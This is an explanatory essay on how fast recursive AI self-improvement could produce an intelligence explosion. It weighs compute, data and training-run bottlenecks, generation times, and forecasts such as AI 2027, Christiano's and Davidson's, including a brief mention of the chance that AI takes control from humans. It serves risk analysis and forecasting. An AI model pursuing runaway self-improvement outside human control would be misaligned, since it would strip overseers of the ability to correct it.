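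Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks of roughly fifteen minutes. On METR's programming tests, the best model he cites succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people three hours. He warns that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that real research is much harder than the tests. Anthropic's figures show a similar limit. Its models collaborate on or lead more than 90 per cent of its research tasks, but the company reported no cases in which AI completed one entirely by itself.

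Naam also found that, per researcher, OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) but had run only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. This probably understates what the tokens achieved, because some of them may have gone into planning better experiments or into work other than experiments. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them.

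In a second essay, Naam asks how much running thousands or millions of AI agents at once would help. In Jones's equation, the answer depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of research takes four times as many researchers. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many.

Forecasts of an explosion tend to assume high values of λ. Eth and Davidson give an example in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which is a λ of 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That is a λ of about 1.4, which means each researcher becomes more productive as the number of researchers grows.

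According to Naam, experiments with groups of AI agents have found that large groups finish many tasks sooner, but their ability to solve harder problems rises at best with the logarithm of their number, and sometimes stops rising. Logarithmic returns would be far too weak for an explosion. Suppose a company runs a million AI researchers and then doubles its software efficiency, so it can run two million. If output rises with the logarithm of their number, it increases by only 5 per cent. If β is 0.5, further progress has become 41 per cent harder, so the growth rate falls by about a quarter. It falls again with each later doubling, so progress keeps slowing.

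The evidence about groups of agents may not apply to a whole field of research. A thousand agents working on one puzzle soon get in each other's way. But an AI company also has thousands of separate jobs, such as testing different training settings or fixing different faults, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when the jobs are independent. He doubts that this will be enough, because he expects a self-sustaining loop to require conceptual breakthroughs. Whether it does is one of the main points in dispute, and the history of GPT-2 suggests that a long series of smaller improvements can also produce large gains.

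OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in an 88-hour run with about 10,000 agents working at the same time. The result shows that a large group of agents can solve a very hard problem. But it isn't clear evidence against Naam because, as he points out, the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to a hundred agents, or let a single agent work on it for much longer.

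Naam's argument is also mainly about copies of current models. In a real loop, each round might produce smarter AI researchers as well as more of them, and a group of these might solve problems that no number of today's agents could. His figures are weak evidence about that possibility, but they do undermine the simplest route to an explosion, in which the same kind of AI researcher becomes cheap enough to run in enormous numbers.

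Making researchers faster may help more than adding researchers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person. Since it can also work nights and weekends, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a person does. A fast researcher avoids much of the duplication that λ represents because she can use each result to decide what to try next, while fifty people who start at the same time can't learn from each other's results before they begin.

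Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts need to account for limits on how much research effort people can use at once. Technology has to raise those limits as well as produce more research effort, and the usual models leave that out. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to an explosion eventually, but considers the usual evidence about its timing incomplete. Faster thinking gets around the constraint only where researchers don't have to spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

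## How short can one round of self-improvement be?

The equation for software efficiency treats progress as continuous, with every gain taking effect at once. A real loop has delays, because a company has to test an idea, and usually train a new model, before benefiting from it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one full round, from one AI system to its successor, the generation time. He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. In AI, each step may take months.

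### Why runaway growth needs ever shorter rounds

Suppose an AI's capability, A, starts at 1, and the AI improves at a rate of A² per 90 days. If improvement is continuous, dA/dt = A², and capability becomes infinite on day 90. If each improvement takes effect only at the end of a 90-day round, the same rule becomes

A(next round) = A + A².

| Day | Capability if improvement is continuous | Capability with 90-day rounds |
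|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 | 1 |
| 81 | 10 | 1 |
| 90 | Infinite | 2 |
| 180 | | 6 |
| 270 | | 42 |
| 360 | | 1,806 |
| 450 | | 3.3 million |

Growth in the right-hand column is far faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The curve therefore has no vertical asymptote (a date at which it would rise without limit). Ord shows that this holds however large the gains are, as long as the rounds never get shorter than some minimum.

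A loop can reach infinity by a definite date only if the lengths of all its rounds add up to a finite total and its gains add up without limit. If the rounds last 90 days, 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 180 days. If they last 90, 45, 30 and 22.5 days (90 divided by the number of the round), they also shrink towards zero, but not fast enough. The first million rounds take about three and a half years, and the total keeps rising without limit. On this second schedule, capability never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A.

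Ord also found a continuous equation that behaves this way, dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It overtakes every exponential curve but always stays finite. This is a rare borderline case among continuous equations, but it is how accelerating growth normally behaves when rounds have a fixed length.

Some of the fastest forecasts get their speed from the last stretch before the asymptote, though foom doesn't require infinite capability. In Bostrom's model, going from a hundred to a thousand times the starting level takes about a week. In the loop with returns to research (r) of 2, doublings become daily after a little over a year. Both results assume that by then each improvement contributes to the next within days or hours. If a round still takes a month, the models stop being a good guide well before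 growth gets that fast.

But Ord's result doesn't rule out a takeoff in days. If each round in the table lasted an hour, capability would pass three million in five hours without ever becoming infinite. So we need to know how long real rounds take and how much each one adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program around itself. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print circuits on chips takes decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same. If rounds reach a minimum length and each brings the same percentage improvement, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a steady exponential, though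 possibly a very fast one.

### The parts of a round

A company that wants a better model needs ideas, code to try them, small experiments, a full training run and tests of the result. Before the final run, companies try out ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

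| Part of a round | How long it takes now | What limits further shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and code | Minutes to days for an AI agent, longer for hard problems | Speed of thought and quality of judgement |
| Small experiments | Under two hours to train a model like GPT-2, longer for larger trials | Chips, and how well small results predict large ones |
| Full training run | About three months for a leading model in 2025 | Chips, and how far the work can be spread across them |
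| Testing | Minutes for short tasks, many hours for long ones | Length of the tasks that matter |

The figure for the full run comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At the time, successive leading models were one to two years apart. A company can work on the next model while the current one trains, but its AI researchers can't use a new model's abilities until enough of its training has finished.

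Training runs have been getting longer, while a takeoff in hours or days would need them to get shorter. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects leading runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, with a 90 per cent range of 2025 to 2029, and says there are economic reasons not to train for longer than nine months. Companies have chosen long runs to get better models, though, so this trend doesn't show how quickly they could train one if speed mattered more.

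Testing could take less time if the only goal were self-improvement, because the AI could skip many of the checks that a company makes before selling a model to the public. It would still have to test whether its successor was better at research, which is hard to measure with short tasks. If the test is a project that takes a person a month, or about 160 working hours, an AI that works ten times as fast would need 16 hours to complete it.

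### Ten rounds in a day

Ten rounds in one day leave 2.4 hours for each. A 90-day round lasts 2,160 hours, so the company would have to make every part of it, including any waiting, 900 times shorter.

If AI can make nine tenths of the 90-day round almost instantaneous, but nobody can shorten the remaining tenth, the round still takes at least nine days, however intelligent the AI is. Ten rounds then take at least 90 days. This is still a tenfold speed-up, which Ord considers potentially dangerous because it would pack a decade of progress into a year. For a round to take 2.4 hours, the part that nobody can shorten must be at most 1/900 of the original round.

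A tenth is only an example, but the same arithmetic applies to work that people still have to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that if AI can do a share α of research tasks, research capacity can never exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

even with unlimited compute. L is the capacity of the human researchers working alone, and σ, which is below 1 here, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is ten times what people could do alone. If σ is 0.5, it is a hundred times, which might cut a 90-day round to about 22 hours. A 900-fold increase would require AI to do all but one thirtieth of the tasks.

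The limit disappears if AI can do everything, as New Things Under the Sun (2022) explains in an article on an economic model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In its simplified example, robots take over all invention, and civilisation goes from using the sunlight that reaches one planet to using the energy of a whole galaxy in under three months. But even light takes far longer than that to cross a galaxy, so full automation removes the wait for people but not the other delays.

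### Whether thinking can replace compute

AI agents, experiments and training runs all need chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat a chip shortage for each of these as a separate possible bottleneck. A company with a fixed number of chips can run more AI agents as researchers, but this may leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

Clever researchers can partly make up for this by choosing their experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how far this works. They combine research compute, K, and research labour, L, in a standard economic formula for total research effort:

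F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and γ is one half. Multiplying labour by 100 then raises research effort about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, effort slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. If σ is 0, extra labour doesn't raise effort without extra compute.

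If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, during which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

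Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Compute became cheaper, but the models grew so much that the price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as we'd expect if they couldn't easily replace large experiments with more staff. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

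The contradiction comes from a disagreement about what researchers need, and the data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong, since it treats the number of large experiments as constant. Denain and Wu later found that final training runs take up less than half of research and development compute, which also fits poorly with the assumption, though the categories aren't identical.

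The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 when they leave out the years before 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The compute bottleneck therefore remains a serious possibility that nobody has measured well. Even a high σ wouldn't make rounds short by itself. AI researchers would need fewer experiments, but the ones they did need would still take time to run.

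### Data and chip factories

An AI's next model may also need to learn from examples of research skills that people have never written down, such as how to judge whether a strange result is worth following up. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that this would add years to a takeoff. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and researchers would then need more time to work out how to use them.

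Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for training AI models. He says his company depends on a few human experts to design the tasks, and that people who try to produce them too quickly will "just produce slop".

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data will slow self-improvement. One reason is what it calls a paradigm tax. Current models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. A method newly invented by an AI has none, so the AI may be worse at using it than at using human methods. The AI also has to produce training data better than anything human experts can provide.

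Each round might then take 50 per cent longer, but if the handicap stays the same, rounds that were getting shorter would keep getting shorter. The article says it would be surprising if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. This reasoning is sound as long as the handicap doesn't grow. It might grow if new methods became increasingly unlike anything in the human record, or disappear if AI became able to learn from a few examples, as people do. A model that could master an unfamiliar method from one short description would be good evidence against Reed's argument.

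Even the more optimistic side of this dispute expects some of the work to take months. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Most of these recordings would be for jobs outside AI research, so making them wouldn't delay self-improvement itself. But a takeoff couldn't reach the rest of the economy in days unless AI could learn those jobs without such recordings.

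New hardware takes even longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the world's total stock doubles every seven months, it grows by only about 2 per cent in a week. A better chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips, which typically takes months for advanced ones. In a 1985 model of an intelligence explosion, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers would halve the time each doubling of computer speed takes, from two years to one, then six months, and so on. The whole series of doublings would still take four years, even though the model ignores limits on manufacturing.

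### Shortening or skipping the training run

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, find possible ways around two obstacles, long training runs and expensive experiments. Without training a new model from scratch, an AI could make itself cheaper to run, use better tools or improve through further training.

A company could also use better algorithms to train faster. If a new method halves the computation needed, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought therefore expects training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up. In its central case, software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles. Accounting for retraining raises this to six, because one doubling is used to shorten the run. Cutting a 90-day run to 2.4 hours this way would take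 almost ten doublings, none of which would make the model more capable.

Forethought also built a simple model of an explosion that begins when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
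|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining slows the explosion but doesn't stop it. The model treats retraining as continuous. If rounds instead have a minimum length, Ord's result rules out the infinity in the last two columns, and the real process would probably be slower near the end. Even without retraining, the fastest case takes more than a month. The note describes itself as rough, though, and assuming a much faster start could give a shorter time.

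The best evidence for very short rounds would be a model with fixed weights that kept getting much better at AI research as it rewrote its own tools and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, but only on programming tests. An AI that could learn permanently while it worked, as people do, would be more significant because it might not need separate training runs.

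Small experiments can also save time. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computation one large test would take. Whitfill and Wu assume in their second estimate that this ability is fixed. An AI that became much better at such predictions would be less limited by computation, even if large experiments were hard to replace in the past.

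But some methods work well only at large scale, so small tests can miss them. Forethought, though generally sympathetic to the idea of a software explosion, says that dependence on scale could very plausibly prevent one. In its example, software would progress half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would also halve r. Researchers could check how reliable small tests are by recording their predictions from them before each large run. If the predictions were accurate for entirely new kinds of network as well as for small adjustments to familiar ones, much shorter rounds would be more plausible.

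An overhang would let an AI gain from a discovery without waiting for anyone to build hardware. A company that used a quarter of its chips for research could quadruple its research compute overnight by cutting off its customers. A method that let AI researchers run on a hundredth of the compute would have a larger effect, since the same chips could run a hundred times as many that day. Each gain happens only once, and the AI would have to make another discovery of the same size to repeat the second. Companies are buying chips as fast as they can, which suggests that few are idle, so a large overhang would have to come from a big improvement in algorithms.

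### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to learn like the human brain, expects such an improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent but that another kind of AI will. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning system, not yet understood, that lets people found companies and invent new sciences without help from a more intelligent being. He thinks that if researchers discovered how it works, they could train an AI of human ability from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card.

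Byrnes therefore sees no need for ten rounds of self-improvement. He guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from an AI that seems irrelevant to one that far surpasses people. *AI 2027*, a forecast about language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. In Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so progress would be very fast even if effort didn't rise. Existing data centres could then run hundreds of millions of these AIs at once. He also points to a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the brain, which researchers could search for further tricks once they understood the basic design.

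This argument avoids most of the objections to a rapid loop. It needs only one very large gain, which fixed generation times don't prevent. Byrnes expects each training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks, but he doesn't rule out a single run taking the new kind of AI past both human and superhuman levels within the same week.

That is the low end of Byrnes's range. He puts the whole transition, from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, at between zero and two years, so even he doesn't predict that it will take days. His estimates also depend on a learning method that nobody has found. Christiano's objection applies to this method too. If such a powerful method exists, people should find weaker versions first, especially if they can test them on cheap hardware. Byrnes grants that sudden, profitable breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare, but cites examples such as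 wheels on suitcases. He also says he can't think of anything that would hold the new AI back at a mediocre level for years.

The answer could be any of the usual problems with a new technology, such as training that fails at larger scale or a missing ability that takes years to understand. Language models had many of these problems, and turning GPT-2 into a useful programmer took several years. Byrnes would reply that language models learn by imitating human text, so their history is a poor guide. We can't test that reply on a system that doesn't exist, but some results would make his scenario much more likely. One would be a small program, trained on a few chips without human text, that learned unfamiliar subjects from as little experience as a person needs. If it went from toy problems to original research within weeks, the length of a language model's training run would no longer be much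 evidence of how fast a takeoff could be. If new methods instead improved over several years, with many groups building useful but limited versions, his case for a sudden jump would be much weaker.

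## How many years could faster research save?

Most critics of foom expect AI to take over AI research step by step, starting with programming and routine experiments, so a system that would have arrived in 2050 might arrive in 2040 or 2035. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, says this automation is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and is in some sense already happening. It could bring the familiar kind of AI sooner, or it could change the nature of AI itself.

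### From a speed-up to a date

Let m be the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it. If m stays constant, work that would have taken ten years takes 10/m years.

| Speed-up (m) | Ten years of progress take | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 9 years |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 9.9 years |
| 3,650 | 1 day | Almost 10 years |

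Moderate speed-ups account for most of the time saved. Going from a tenfold speed-up to a 3,650-fold one cuts the time needed for the decade of research from a year to a day, but it brings the final milestone forward by only one more year. The timeline therefore depends heavily on whether m is 1 or 5 and very little on whether it is 50 or 5,000. The dispute over takeoff speed is entirely about the second difference.

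Faster research can bring a milestone forward by decades only if it was decades away at the old pace. Research that stays at twice the old pace saves twenty years on a milestone that was forty years away, but only two years on one that was four years away.

The years saved also depend on what has sped up. If half of AI progress comes from better software and half from larger training runs, doubling the pace of software research makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Making researchers twice as productive does even less if they still have to wait for experiments. The best current estimate of m is also rough. Rodriguez reports that METR's figure of about 2 for Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so ten years of progress could take anywhere from 7.7 years to 3.3.

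### If the speed-up keeps growing

Nobody in this debate expects m to stay constant for long, although that is the simplest assumption. Every case in the next table starts with a speed-up of 2.

| What happens to m | Ten years of progress take |
|---|---|
| Falls back to 1 after two years | 8 years |
| Stays at 2 | 5 years |
| Doubles every calendar year | 2.2 years |
| Doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 1.4 years |

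The first row is a growth spurt of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In the third row, m grows on a fixed schedule, perhaps because companies keep buying more chips. Only in the last row does progress itself raise the speed-up:

dP/dt = 2 × 2^(P/2),

where P is the progress made so far, measured in years at the old pace, and t is time in years. The first year's worth of progress takes five months. The tenth takes one week, because by then m has risen to about 64.

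That last week looks like foom, but it comes after more than sixteen months of visible acceleration. The same loop would have to start with a speed-up of about 146 to fit all ten years' worth of progress into one week, and its rounds of improvement would have to be short enough for each gain to contribute to the next within days. Still, two people who agree that m is 2 today can reasonably disagree about whether the next decade's progress will take eight years or less than a year and a half. Most of the forecasts below differ because people disagree about how m will change.

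### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He also used this test in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. The world economy has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring the fastest economic growth in history, and growth would then speed up further.

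He expected a slow takeoff because weaker AI would already have transformed the world before anyone built a very powerful system. He thought that people who expected a fast takeoff believed something would make weak AI far less useful. In his view, at least four years of extraordinary growth would precede the most dramatic part, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the world might look fairly normal until the last few weeks.

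A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows how close a slow takeoff can be to a fast one. Suppose that AI can fully replace human workers and that AI output triples every year, while human output stays at 1. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, slightly less than a doubling. With some growth in human output, the economy would have completed a four-year doubling just before the one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would count as slow.

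If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI output is an eighth of human output. The economy has barely grown before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. But AI takes about three years to go from a thousandth of human output to equalling it, so a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition can be far slower than foom. The comment raises the probability of a fast takeoff by that definition from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

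Economic output may also be the wrong measure of a takeoff's speed, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues. An AI could make enormous progress inside a company before many businesses used it. The goods that AI doesn't make cheaper also limit how much output grows. If half of everything people buy becomes ten times cheaper and the rest stays the same price, the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the money buys only twice as much. These are good reasons not to wait for growth statistics before deciding that a takeoff has begun.

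By November 2026, Christiano expected much faster progress than his 2018 position might suggest. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In a series of public lectures he had just given, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could supply a number for a related forecast, the chance that AI takes control from humans. His one-in-three estimate presumably also rests on judgement.

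If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, the world economy would not have completed a four-year doubling first. If the economy then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. But he is describing a year in which AI research keeps accelerating from a point that AI has already reached, which doesn't require a jump in days, and his figure leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world ten years earlier.

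One of Christiano's reasons is the recent advances in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that the advances AI brought about in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. If AI research sped up as much, by a factor of 120, a decade's progress would take about a month.

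Counting advances in mathematics is subjective, so the figure of 120 is only an illustration. A mathematician can also check a proof without training a new model, while an AI researcher often can't tell whether an idea works until the experiment is finished. Christiano acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but said it also attracts much more money and attention. The example is good evidence that a field can speed up very suddenly once AI can do its central task, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, where that task includes waiting for the compute to run experiments.

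### How much progress might fit into a year

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's 2023 forecast of a gradual but still fast takeoff. He predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. AI counts as able to do a job even if a company would still have to adapt it to the job or connect it to a robot.

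The same article points out that a gradual takeoff can go with a shorter timeline, which the words "slow" and "fast" tend to hide. In one possible world, early AI tools speed up research a little and later ones speed it up a lot. In another, AI doesn't help until somebody finds a crucial insight. The second world has the more sudden takeoff, but if nothing else differs, the first is ahead all the way up to that insight because its researchers have had help from the start.

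In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much an explosion driven by software alone might speed up AI progress. They guessed that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Even ten years of progress in one year would be hundreds of times slower than ten years in a day.

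The estimates depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which nobody knows well. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author accepted as fair the criticism that the model's range for those limits is too narrow. A wider range would make very large explosions more probable, but not necessarily much quicker, because the extra doublings would also take time.

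On 18 November 2026, two weeks after METR reported on Anthropic, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he had updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected, so he thought full automation was nearer. He thought it "could still go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Even if it didn't, he expected automated AI research to make progress much faster.

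He was most uncertain about experiments. Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing by itself. But this doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. If the limit were five times, for example, ten years of progress at today's pace would take at least two more years. Methods that work only at large scale could slow progress further.

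### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a takeoff within months is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It comes with a multiplier for how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress at each stage, not counting growth in the number of chips.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Ten years of algorithmic progress would take |
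|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 2 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 15 days |
| Superintelligence in general | December 2027 | 2,000 | 44 hours |

If the multiplier grows at a constant percentage rate between these dates, the nine months contain about a century of algorithmic progress at the old pace, with roughly seventy years of it in the last month. Progress at the end of the scenario is therefore about as fast as anything Yudkowsky described in 2008, but by then AI has been better than the best human programmers for most of a year.

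A multiplier of 2,000 is also a rate, so it doesn't guarantee that progress will continue. For a decade's worth of improvements to appear in 44 hours, there must still be that many left to find, and each must take effect almost at once. If a useful experiment takes a week, the last row can't be right, however capable the AI is. This objection applies much less to the earlier rows.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less of a speed-up before full automation. In its first update of 2026, the group reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August shortened the timelines only slightly.

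The change in November was far larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. On this forecast, the two milestones might be only months apart.

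Their main evidence was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The forecast was later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. A simple extrapolation of staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave the second half of 2027.

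The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use figures from the same company over the same short period. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates would move together. The forecasters wrote quickly and said there might be errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also couldn't say with confidence why their model had failed to predict the speed-up. That failure is a good reason to expect faster progress than the model predicted in August, but it doesn't justify trusting the model's next date to within a few months.

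Other forecasters who take rapid progress seriously gave longer estimates. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent. After the METR report, Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and he worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

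Naam disagrees more fundamentally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, he returns to the gap between AI's performance on test tasks and on real research. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail. The most optimistic and most sceptical readings of late 2026 therefore rest largely on data from different companies, and they may differ partly because Anthropic's research has sped up more than OpenAI's. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than almost any other technology.

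### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often cited as the leading critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as important, comparing it to the industrial revolution. Their argument is about how long a technology takes to change the world after it is invented.

Narayanan explained the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote in Seoul in July 2026. First, researchers improve the models. Then companies turn them into products, and early users learn how to work with them. Finally, organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, which he expects to take decades. He thinks this last stage has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

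His main example is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and left everything else as it was, which achieved little. The real gains came from putting power wherever it was needed and rearranging the factory around the assembly line. That took forty years, partly because firms also had to change how they trained, hired and managed people.

Slow adaptation limits how much time faster research can save. Suppose a technology needs ten years of research and then forty years of adaptation. Making the research ten times faster would cut the total from fifty years to forty-one, and finishing it in a day would cut the total to about forty. If Narayanan is right about adaptation, an AI takeoff in hours or days in the laboratory would make little difference to when most workplaces change, unless the AI could also speed up the adaptation or do without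 it.

An AI company, though, can use AI in its own research without waiting for other industries to adapt. It already has the computers, the data and a staff willing to reorganise, so the history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI could improve there. In the version of the talk published by AI as Normal Technology, his newsletter with Kapoor, Narayanan calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", because he thinks no achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

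That claim is about jobs, and it could be true even if AI became superhuman at AI research within a year. The framework is therefore a strong argument against the economy being transformed overnight, but a much weaker one against an intelligence explosion inside a company.

### Between days and decades

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed most about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

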